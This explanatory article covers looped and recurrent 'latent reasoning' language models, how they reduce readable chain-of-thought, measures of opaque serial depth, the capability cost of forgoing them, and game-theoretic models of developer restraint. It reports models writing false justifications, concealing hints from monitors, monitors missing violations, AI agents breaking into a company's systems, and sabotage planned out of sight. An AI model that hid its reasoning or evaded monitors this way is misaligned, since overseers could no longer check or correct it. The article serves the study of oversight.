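# Forgoing latent reasoning in frontier AI: acting alone or by agreement

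## How latent reasoning differs from a written chain of thought

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The most capable models, called frontier models, answer a hard question by first producing working text, called the chain of thought, and then the reply that the user sees. People can read the chain of thought, and so can monitors, which are usually other AI models that check it for signs of misbehaviour.

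Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model does in its internal numbers rather than in text. Ordinary models already do some of it between tokens. Newer designs allow much more, which may make models more capable or cheaper to run, but they remove text that developers currently use for oversight. How much they remove depends on the design.

### Why a standard transformer writes things down

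Nearly every frontier model is a transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, current frontier models probably have around 100 layers. Each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic on the vectors and mixes in information from earlier tokens. One trip up the stack is called a forward pass. The network then converts the last vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. That token joins the text, and the next forward pass starts again from the bottom.

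Inside the stack, information moves up through the layers or across from earlier tokens to later ones. Only the token gets from the top layer back to the bottom one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, bases its account of why models reason in text on this fact. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than one forward pass can supply, the model has to write down an intermediate result, read it back in and continue from there.

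A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it writes something, though it does an enormous amount of work in parallel. Many large tasks split up well, but planning often doesn't, because the third move depends on how the second turned out. Complexity theorists study this by asking how deep a circuit of simple operations must be to compute a given function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that an ordinary step-by-step computer can solve efficiently, including one form of planning. These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't establish how elaborate a plan a 100-layer model can form before it has to start writing.

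### A looped model with four layers

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a toy transformer with four layers. In an ordinary forward pass, the data go through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model outputs a token. If the output of layer 3 is fed back into layer 2, so that the data go through that pair three times before reaching layer 4, the path becomes 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The model then does eight layers of processing before it produces any text, but it still has only four layers' worth of parameters, the numbers set during training.

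Engineers call this design recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Its effective depth is the number of layers outside the loop plus the product of the number of layers inside it and the number of passes (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*). For the toy model, that is 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. Some models loop the whole stack. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and by default runs all of them four times for each token, giving an effective depth of 192.

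Looping adds processing but not storage. A second pass through layer 2 applies the same knowledge again, whereas a new layer would add room for more. According to the blog, the looped toy model is no worse for oversight than an eight-layer model without loops, which a developer could always have built. That seems right for a fixed number of loops, but the number can change. Wang and colleagues ran the Ouro models at four, six and eight loops by changing a setting, while a developer who wants twice as many real layers has to train and store them.

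### Three things that people call neuralese

Discussion of latent reasoning is full of the word "neuralese", and people use it for at least three things that carry different risks.

Limited looping within one token, as in the toy model, is the mildest form of latent reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly works this way. The model does more computation between tokens, but the loop ends and the model outputs a token, so long reasoning still has to go through text.

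Unbounded recurrence removes that requirement. The model skips the sampling step and feeds the vector from the top layer straight back into the bottom layer in place of the next token, as the research model Coconut did. In principle, this can run for thousands of steps without producing a readable word. A model uses neuralese in the proper sense when it does most of its reasoning this way.

Latent reasoning is attractive because a vector can carry far more information than a token. The forum post *Reflections on Neuralese* explains that projecting a vector onto the vocabulary and sampling one token loses almost all the information in the last layer. For example, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, has a vocabulary of 262,144 entries, so one token can carry at most 18 bits. Its vectors hold 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits. These figures are upper limits, and a thousandfold gap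 in capacity does not imply anything close to a thousandfold gain in ability. The gap also makes the vectors hard to translate. Any advantage they have over text comes from content that is lost in conversion to tokens, so translating them in the usual way discards the content that matters most for monitoring.

People also use "neuralese" for written reasoning that has drifted from ordinary language. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers and puts little pressure on it to reason clearly, so its chain of thought can pick up private jargon, switch languages or become garbled. The effect for a reader may be much the same as with latent reasoning, but the mechanism differs because every long computation still passes through tokens that began with ordinary meanings. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), writing at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suspect in *An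 Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that developers will find it easier to keep text legible if they stay with designs that force reasoning through it.

Some designs fall between these cases. In "abstract chain of thought", developers add new tokens to the vocabulary, and the tokens acquire their meaning during training. The model still emits discrete symbols one by one, but the symbols have no meaning in any human language.

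### Opaque serial depth

To compare such designs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a single measure. They treat everything a model computes in answering a prompt, over all its forward passes, as one large circuit of simple operations. They then mark the points where the information takes a form that people can read, such as the tokens of the chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of computation between such points. For a function f computed between readable points, the depth is

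Depth(f) = min over circuits C computing f [ max over paths P in C of length(P) ]

The definition measures the longest path through the shallowest circuit that can perform the computation. It allows only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace a long computation with very little depth. Using circuit depth also avoids having to define a "layer", which is hard to do for new designs.

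An operation on one or two numbers adds 1 to the depth. Summing n numbers adds about log₂ n, because the numbers can be added in pairs at the same time, then the results added in pairs, and so on. For example, take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies (1) and applies a simple cut-off function (1), for a depth of 2. The second multiplies (1), sums four numbers (2) and applies the cut-off (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and sums four numbers (2), for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9. Nobody can feasibly find the shallowest possible circuit for a real model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues report upper bounds of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for the larger Gemma 3 27B, each at its maximum text length.

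Their definition leaves the user to decide what counts as readable. They suggest either testing whether the text lets someone answer questions about the model's reasoning, or asking what training optimised the text to do. Sheffield and colleagues specify the criteria in their version, called NLS depth. An output counts as a readable point if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material, if nobody has since widened the range of possible outputs beyond that material, and if nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as some other kind of data. The last condition rules out a workaround in which a developer trains a translator to pack a model's vectors into paragraphs of English and unpack them at the next step. The result would look like written reasoning but work like unbounded recurrence.

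For a standard transformer their measure comes to roughly

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vectors, S the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets round up. Suppose the toy model has vectors of 4,096 numbers and room for 1,048,576 tokens. Each layer then contributes 48 + 20 + 17 = 85.

| Four-layer toy model | Layer passes between readable tokens | NLS depth after 1,000 steps of reasoning |
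|---|---|---|
| Standard, with written reasoning | 4 | 340 |
| Layers 2 and 3 run three times, with written reasoning | 8 | 680 |
| Fully recurrent, no text until the end | 4,000 | 340,000 |

In the standard and looped models, depth stays the same however long the model reasons, because the count restarts with each token. In the fully recurrent model, it grows with every step. Depth can also grow in one variant of the looped model. Transformers keep a cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens to use in processing later ones, and normally each layer reads only what the same layer stored. If the passes of a loop share one cache, an early pass on the next token can use results from a late pass on the current one, so information can return to the early passes without going through the text. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that depth in such a model grows in proportion to the number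 of tokens, so knowing that a design is "looped" is not enough to tell how much hidden reasoning it allows.

Even a modest loop adds a lot of depth compared with the historical trend. Sheffield and colleagues estimate from open models and the growth of training budgets that depth under conventional scaling rises by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. A developer that runs its model's whole stack of layers twice doubles the depth at once.

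The measure has faults, some of which its designers point out. The score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, includes 12,200 units from a repetitive normalisation routine that handles 16 numbers at a time, uses no learned parameters and could not plausibly hide a plan. A chain of thought that has turned to gibberish also scores the same as one in plain English. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a score that developers can calculate before training starts. The two versions of the measure also give different totals for the same network. Gemma 3 1B scores 4,490 by DeepMind's method and 1,954 by Redwood's, so scores are meaningful only as ratios between models measured the same way. Above all, depth measures only how much a model could do out of sight, not what it does there.

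### What reading the chain of thought catches and misses

A chain-of-thought monitor can fail for two reasons. The text may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, which is a failure of faithfulness, or it may contain what the monitor needs and the monitor may still miss it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing the two separately. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) had already called chain-of-thought monitoring imperfect, promising and possibly fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and later evidence supports all three descriptions.

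The best-known results on faithfulness date from April 2025, when researchers at Anthropic put hints into test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications. Zaman and Srivastava have since shown that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful under other measures.

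The 25% figure also may not apply to dangerous behaviour in general, because using a hint takes so little reasoning that a model doesn't have to write any of it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies in which models could do well only by reasoning in text, and those models struggled to evade a monitor. They add that enough training aimed at evasion would probably succeed eventually.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the broadest evidence. In its three kinds of test, a monitor reads the chain of thought and tries to identify whether someone altered the prompt, which steps led to the answer, or whether the answer has some property of interest. Monitors given the reasoning did better than monitors given only actions, and the frontier models in the study were "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable".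 Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. At a given level of capability, a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a bigger one that reasons briefly, but it takes more computing power to run, so easier oversight can require extra computing power even without a change of architecture. Monitoring can also improve when the monitor has more computing time or can use follow-up questions.

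Those tests came before Astra, and a more recent result conflicts with them. The UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records from a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame reports that OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily allowed it to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. One comparison of unknown size can't overturn the ICML results, but it suggests that a plausible rationale can lead a monitor to dismiss actions it would have flagged if it had seen them alone.

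Monitorability also seems to be falling. In March 2026 OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Some architectural changes improve ability without a chain of thought, as does better text prediction. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more ability without a chain of thought. A developer that refused every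 form of looping would therefore slow the decline at best. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's newer models, reports the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

There is little direct evidence on how looping affects monitorability. When Wang and colleagues doubled the loops in the smaller Ouro model from four to eight and told it to conceal a hint, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. The score barely changed on five of the eight tasks, and looped models as a group were no less monitorable than comparable models without loops. These are small models, and the extra loops barely changed their accuracy on most tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence about a frontier model whose developer trained it to benefit from depth. Further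 training may also restore some of the lost monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Today a model may leave something out of its text, but if it needs a long series of steps to plan sabotage, much of the planning has to appear there. A fully recurrent model with enough opaque depth could do that planning without writing it down. Sheffield and colleagues expect that ordinary training pressure against visible misbehaviour would push incriminating thoughts out of such a model's text much more readily. Researchers would then have to read the vectors instead. A Google DeepMind team says it can often work out what the hidden states of one experimental text model encode.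 Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such methods can fully replace readable text, and expect them to work less well on larger models.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A developer that adopts hidden reasoning gains from it directly. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that recurrent depth gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. That is worth money whether or not rivals follow. Developers also have their own reasons to keep reasoning legible. OpenAI has said that reading chains of thought helped it catch misaligned behaviour while it was training a model. But much of the harm that monitoring is meant to prevent falls on other people. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had no say in how OpenAI designed or monitored the agents that broke into its systems in July 2026.

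A developer that forgoes latent reasoning alone gives up capability, loses ground to its rivals, and removes only the danger from its own models. If its rivals also abstain, it gives up the same capability but loses no ground to them, and a much larger share of the public risk is removed. Pollution problems have the same structure, and this is why the forum post *What is neuralese?* expects companies to continue from limited looping to the full version unless regulation or their own employees stop them.

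## How much capability a developer gives up by forgoing latent reasoning

The monitorability tax is the capability a developer gives up, or the extra money it spends, to keep its model's reasoning readable. A developer might accept a small tax alone, but a large one would make it hard to keep forgoing latent reasoning while rivals use it. Published results range from a small benefit to a severalfold handicap for the developer that forgoes it, mostly because researchers hold different factors constant when they compare models.

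*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, gives the example of a 12-layer model looped so that each token passes through 24 layers. The looped model stores half the weights of an ordinary 24-layer model, but it does about as much arithmetic per token and needs as much cache memory. Outperforming an ordinary 12-layer model, which takes half as much compute to run, is therefore weak evidence for looping. A developer deciding whether to loop would want to know whether the looped model outperforms the 24-layer one, and whether using the same compute for a longer chain of thought would help more.

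### Coconut and Huginn

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) built Meta's fully recurrent research model, Coconut, from GPT-2, a small model that was already five years old. They first trained it to write out full solutions. At each later stage, they replaced the first remaining written step with one or more vector passes, until the model reasoned entirely in vectors and wrote only the answer.

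Hao and colleagues compared Coconut with the same GPT-2 trained on written solutions, so the two models had the same number of parameters but used different amounts of computation per answer. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, Coconut needed an average of 8.2 forward passes, compared with 25.0 for written reasoning, but its accuracy was about eight percentage points lower. Coconut was more accurate on two sets of logic puzzles, one of which the team had designed to require a lot of searching. Hao and colleagues suggest that this is because a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, which lets the model explore them in parallel, while a written solution has to commit to one. That may be right, but a control version that used fixed filler tokens instead of the vectors did about as well on the search puzzles, so the extra passes may have mattered more than what the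 vectors contained.

Coconut hasn't grown much since. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces it on three models, the largest of which has 4 billion parameters.

Huginn, the recurrent-depth model that Geiping and colleagues describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), loops within a token instead. It has 3.5 billion parameters, with two layers at the start, four in the middle that it repeats, and two at the end. It was trained on the order of a trillion tokens. Geiping and colleagues found that repeating the middle layers more times when the model answers dramatically improved performance on reasoning tasks. They call Huginn a proof of concept, and they trained only one model at that scale. Each repetition adds computation, so the result shows that a looped model can use extra computation, but not that looping is the best way to use it.

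### Ouro against larger models

The most quoted evidence that forgoing latent reasoning gives up a lot of capability comes from ByteDance's Ouro models. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained four-loop versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. They report that these models match ordinary ones with two to three times as many parameters on most benchmarks.

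The table compares the larger Ouro model with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary Alibaba model with three times as many parameters. The last five rows are for versions further trained to write out a chain of thought, which Ouro does in addition to looping.

| Test | Ouro 2.6B, four loops | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 55.7 | 53.7 |
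| MMLU (general exam questions) | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 78.7 | 84.8 |
| AIME 2024, one attempt, with written reasoning | 64.7 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025, one attempt, with written reasoning | 50.3 | 66.7 |
| OlympiadBench, with written reasoning | 76.4 | 75.3 |
| SuperGPQA, with written reasoning | 53.7 | 48.0 |
| GPQA, with written reasoning | 52.7 | 59.1 |

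This is impressive for a model of 2.6 billion parameters, but Ouro runs those parameters four times for each token. That takes about as much arithmetic as running 10.4 billion parameters once, which is more than Qwen3-8B needs. Ouro does save memory, which matters a lot on a phone but less in a data centre.

Ouro compares well on training computation. Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter used, per token) its training took about three and a half times as much arithmetic as Ouro's. But the two models also learned from different data, and nobody can separate the effect of the data from the effect of the loops. Ouro's largest lead is 28 points on MATH500, yet it scores slightly lower than Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, another maths test. A general advantage in reasoning would probably have appeared on both, so I think much of the MATH500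 lead comes from the training data.

Zhu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on what looping improves. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so looping didn't increase how much they could store. At that rate, the larger Ouro model can hold about 5 billion bits and an 8-billion-parameter model about 16 billion. Looping did help with tasks that required the model to combine facts it already had. A developer that forgoes looping therefore gives up some skill in multi-step problems, but would need more parameters to store more knowledge with or without it.

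### Comparisons at equal cost

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, asked how a looped model compares with an ordinary one that does the same amount of computation. They trained 116 small models, all 20 layers deep in terms of the work done per token. Some had 20 separate layers, and others reached that depth by repeating a smaller block two, four or eight times. They then fitted this formula to each model's loss, its error in predicting unseen text:

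Loss = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

N_once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, N_rec is the number in the looped block, r is the number of passes, and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. The important one is φ, which measures how much repeating a layer is worth, on a scale where 0 means nothing and 1 means as much as adding a new layer. Schwethelm and colleagues measured φ at 0.46.

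A model with two layers at each end that run once and four in the middle that run four times stores 8 layers but does as much computation as an ordinary model with 20. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, it predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 4 + 1.9 × 4 = 11.6 layers. In the paper's example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion. The looped models did worse than ordinary ones at all six training budgets, and the gap grew with the number of loops. A four-loop model still did worse in a test with about 20 times the largest of those budgets. For designs like these, a developer that forgoes looping gets a better model for the same training budget.

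*SMELT* reaches the opposite result with mixture-of-experts models, a design that many large models now use. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Engineers can therefore add parameters without adding much arithmetic, which lets a looped model recover the storage it lost in the Schwethelm comparison. In one comparison, the looped model ran the middle 6 of its 12 layers twice. The researchers offset the arithmetic of the extra passes by shortening the model's vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056, and restored the lost parameters by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. Arithmetic per token, total parameters and cache memory all ended up within 4% of the ordinary model's.

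They trained such pairs at sizes up to 54 billion parameters, using the same data for both models in each pair. The looped design reached the same loss with 6.8–10.0% less training computation at a budget of 10²⁰ operations, and with 14.7–18.0% less at 10²¹. It also did better in 83 of 96 comparisons on a suite of 22 benchmark tasks, by more than its lower loss would predict, and its loss improved most on computer code. Extrapolating the fitted curves to 10²² operations gives a reduction in training computation of about 20–24%, but for two of the three groups of models the uncertainty range runs from zero to about 50%.

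Other matched comparisons give mixed results. According to the review in *SMELT*, LoopMoE equalised parameters and arithmetic, but not cache memory, and its looped models did better on eight of nine benchmarks at 3 billion parameters and on all nine at 9 billion. In another study, looped mixture-of-experts models beat ordinary dense models but had a higher loss than ordinary mixture-of-experts models. Schwethelm and colleagues report that in earlier work, looped models given equal computation tended to do worse on prediction and factual knowledge but to match or beat ordinary models on reasoning, which may explain some of the disagreement. Frontier developers care a great deal about reasoning, so an estimate based on prediction loss alone may understate what they give up by forgoing latent reasoning.

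### Why the gain from more loops runs out

The matched experiments give little support for the idea that if one repeat helps, a hundred would help more. In *SMELT*, two passes beat three or four, because each further pass required a narrower model. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) models the benefit of recurrence as bounded, with a limit that depends on how many experts are inactive for each token. *Parcae* (2026) is more favourable to long loops. With the number of parameters fixed, its best loop count rises by a factor of about 2.5 for each tenfold increase in training budget. But a frontier developer with ten times the budget would normally train a bigger model as well, and in *Parcae*, extra loops when the model answers also gave diminishing returns.

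Small experiments may also favour the wrong design. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) compares seven ways of looping layers in models of 70 to 500 million parameters. Repeating only the middle layers worked best with a small training budget, but repeating all the layers could reach a lower loss when compute was not limited.

Loops also use computation that could go to written reasoning instead. Four passes through Ouro's layers take about four times as much computation as one, so a network of the same size without loops could write about 4,000 tokens with the computation Ouro needs for 1,000. The longer text would be easier to monitor if the finding of Guan and colleagues about long chains of thought carries over. It is an open question whether it would produce better answers. The matched studies scored their models mostly on text prediction and short benchmark questions, so they provide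 little evidence about hour-long tasks with long chains of thought.

Long recurrence is also hard to train. Training a looped network requires tracing each error back through every pass, and small disturbances can grow along the way. Zhu and colleagues started Ouro with eight loops, saw sudden jumps in its loss, and cut the number to four. Engineers can save computation by tracing errors back through only the last few passes. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) treats this as a trade-off, since the saved computation can go toward more loops or more data, but each loop helps less. Schwethelm and colleagues found that it lowered φ from 0.46 to 0.38. They also found that giving the model several parallel channels between loops raised φ to 0.65, so better engineering could increase the capability a developer gives up by forgoing latent reasoning.

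Fully recurrent models are harder to train. A model learns to write a chain of thought partly from the human reasoning in its pretraining text, but there is no comparable body of reasoning in vectors. Hao and colleagues had to train Coconut on written solutions first, then replace the written steps with vectors in stages. When they skipped those stages and trained on questions and answers alone, Coconut did no better than a model with no chain of thought. Training is also slower, because a fully recurrent model needs the vector from one position before it can start the next, while an ordinary model can process every position in a known text at once.

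Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to reason in vectors without examples. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) notes that it has so far helped latent-reasoning models little, and proposes rewarding the intermediate vectors as well as the final answer. Zhu and colleagues tried two versions of reinforcement learning on Ouro, and neither improved on the earlier training. The obstacles they describe don't look permanent. They blame part of the result on software that assumes every token takes the same path through the network, and suggest that such small, heavily trained models may have had little left to gain.

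Researchers are still trying to build models with unbounded recurrence. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a model that writes tokens but also carries a hidden vector from each token to the next, so its unbroken chain of computation grows with the length of the text. Zhang tries to recover some speed by doing part of the work on known text in parallel, and acknowledges in the abstract that any gains in reasoning "remain to be established".

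### What Astra and GLM-5.4 add

The matched comparisons show much smaller compute savings from looping than coverage of GPT-6 Astra has claimed. Astra is the obvious source of evidence at frontier scale, and its reportedly low cost per task has encouraged the view that looping saves a lot of money. Kahn (2026), in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, states that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but he doesn't name the studies behind this figure. Research on looping does report savings of 50% or more, but in stored parameters. Ouro's claimed two- to threefold advantage, for example, means 50–67% fewer parameters.

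Cost per task is also a poor measure of what looping contributes. It depends on the cost of each token and the number of tokens the model uses, and looping a given network makes each token more expensive. Looping therefore lowers the cost per task only if the developer can use a smaller network or the model finishes in fewer tokens. Better data, more reinforcement learning and newer chips can all lower it without looping.

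Astra's benchmark scores have the same problem. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, found Astra better than GPT-5.6 at practically everything and cites a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3", reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. The higher score came with context-management features that OpenAI designed. Because the surrounding software can move a score by about 37 points, the gap between two generations of models can't measure the value of a loop.

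GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in November 2026, offers slightly better evidence because Z.ai has described how it made the change. According to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, Z.ai found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones given the same amount of computation. It therefore adapted GLM-5, a finished model with 750 billion parameters, to run 28 of its layers twice. In a controlled test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this method noticeably improved performance for about 10% more training computation. Z.ai reports the largest gains in maths, scientific reasoning and tasks with long inputs.

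Z.ai also claims that GLM-5.4 is comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but looping alone is unlikely to account for that. Even if the company had repeated every layer, and a repeated layer were worth as much as a new one, the model would be equivalent to one with 1.5 trillion parameters. With the value of φ that Schwethelm and colleagues measured, it would be equivalent to one with about 1 trillion. Their formula comes from much smaller models and may not hold at this size. However, Z.ai has not supported its claim with full benchmark tables or independent tests. It also admits that the model sometimes reasons and checks itself for too long, which would reduce any saving.

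The conversion method matters for restraint even if the headline claim is wrong. If a developer can add loops to a finished model for roughly a tenth more training computation, it doesn't have to commit to latent reasoning years in advance. A developer that abstains today can catch up later with fairly little computation, so it gives up less by waiting. For the same reason, a developer that has promised to abstain can break that promise quickly.

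### An estimate of the tax

The evidence suggests that a developer that forgoes limited looping would need between zero and about 30% more training computation to reach the same performance. The lower bound is zero because a developer that wouldn't benefit from looping can leave it out, as the results of Schwethelm and colleagues suggest many should. The savings measured in *SMELT* imply that a developer without loops would need 7–22% more computation, and the extrapolation to 10²² operations raises the upper figure to about 31%. A frontier developer could make up a difference in this range by buying more computation, though at real expense. The difference could be larger if the advantage on reasoning tasks grows with scale or if engineers find better ways to loop.

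Developers give up almost no capability at present by forgoing full recurrence, since no published experiment shows a fully recurrent model beating written reasoning at anything near frontier scale. Full recurrence is also the most dangerous option, because it would remove the most reasoning from human oversight. The capability loss could grow quickly if someone solves the problem of training these models, and developers would then have a much stronger reason to adopt them.

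The largest matched runs in *SMELT* used about 2 × 10²¹ operations. *SMELT* says that predicting the result at budgets such as 10²⁵, several thousand times larger, would require training runs at that scale. The missing measurement is a comparison of two frontier-scale models, one looped and one not, trained with the same data, budget and reinforcement learning. Both would attempt long, difficult tasks with equal compute per task, and the model without loops could use the compute it saves for a longer chain of thought.

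## Whether a safety-focused developer should hold back alone

A developer that forgoes latent reasoning cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same, and its best choice may depend on what they do. Two simple games show how, with two equally strong developers each choosing whether to keep their models' reasoning legible or adopt latent reasoning. The payoffs are illustrative, not estimates, and each developer scores 0 if both keep reasoning legible.

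### Two games with different answers

In one game, a developer that adopts latent reasoning alone takes 3 points of business from its rival. Each adoption also lowers both developers' scores by 2 points, because it adds to the chance of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. The lone adopter therefore gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the holdout gets −3 − 2 = −5. If both adopt, neither takes business from the other, and each loses 2 + 2 = 4 points.

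The other game changes only the harm. The first adoption lowers both developers' payoffs by 5, and a second does no further harm, as if one uncontrolled model were enough to ruin everyone.

| Outcome for one developer | Harm adds up (prisoner's dilemma) | First adoption does all the harm (assurance game) |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay legible | 0 | 0 |
| It adopts alone | 1 | −2 |
| Its rival adopts alone | −5 | −8 |
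| Both adopt | −4 | −5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer always does one point better by adopting latent reasoning. It gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival stays legible, and −4 instead of −5 if the rival doesn't. Both developers therefore adopt and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither adopted.

In the assurance game, no developer gains by adopting latent reasoning first, but one whose rival has adopted it loses less by doing the same. Each developer's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival stays legible with probability q, staying legible has an expected payoff of −8(1 − q) and adopting has one of −2q − 5(1 − q), so staying legible is better when q is above 0.6. That level of confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of staying legible, the chance that all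 five do is only 59%.

Latent reasoning probably involves both kinds of harm. Each developer's agents can cause break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, so the harm adds up across developers. Losing control of one very capable model could do most of the possible damage at once.

Public statements don't show which game developers think they are playing. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. A developer could honestly give that answer in either the assurance game or the prisoner's dilemma, because in both it prefers joint restraint to a race. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, it would still be tempted to adopt latent reasoning once its rivals had stopped.

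### How transparency and trust affect a race

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from those Davos remarks and ask why coordination is hard. They model two firms that advance a technology at the same speed until each chooses to stop permanently. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently reduce both firms' profits to zero, and this risk depends only on how far the leading firm has advanced. Once both firms stop, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

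A firm deciding whether to continue compares the percentage by which further progress would raise its profit with the rate at which disaster would destroy it. The model's ceiling is the first technology level t at which

∂ log π(x, t)/∂x, evaluated at x = t, ≤ λ(t)

where π is a firm's profit, x is its own technology, t is its rival's and λ is the disaster rate. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see each other stop immediately, neither goes past this ceiling. A firm left alone there would choose to stop, so its rival can stop first without fear of being left behind.

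Competing firms still develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further. In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with their technology. For one set of the example's parameters, the formulas give a monopolist's stopping point of about 1.9 and a ceiling of about 3.5.

The result changes when news travels slowly. A firm that stops then loses ground until its rival notices, and the rival's progress keeps the danger alive in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the detection rate below which racing forever becomes a stable outcome:

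critical detection rate = rα / (λ − α + β)

Here r is the rate at which firms discount future profit, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers that profit. With the paper's values (r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1), the threshold detection rate is 1/15, so firms can tolerate an average delay of up to 15 units of time. A higher disaster rate lets them tolerate a longer delay. If detection is faster than the threshold, both firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so they overshoot the ceiling. The overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection speeds up.

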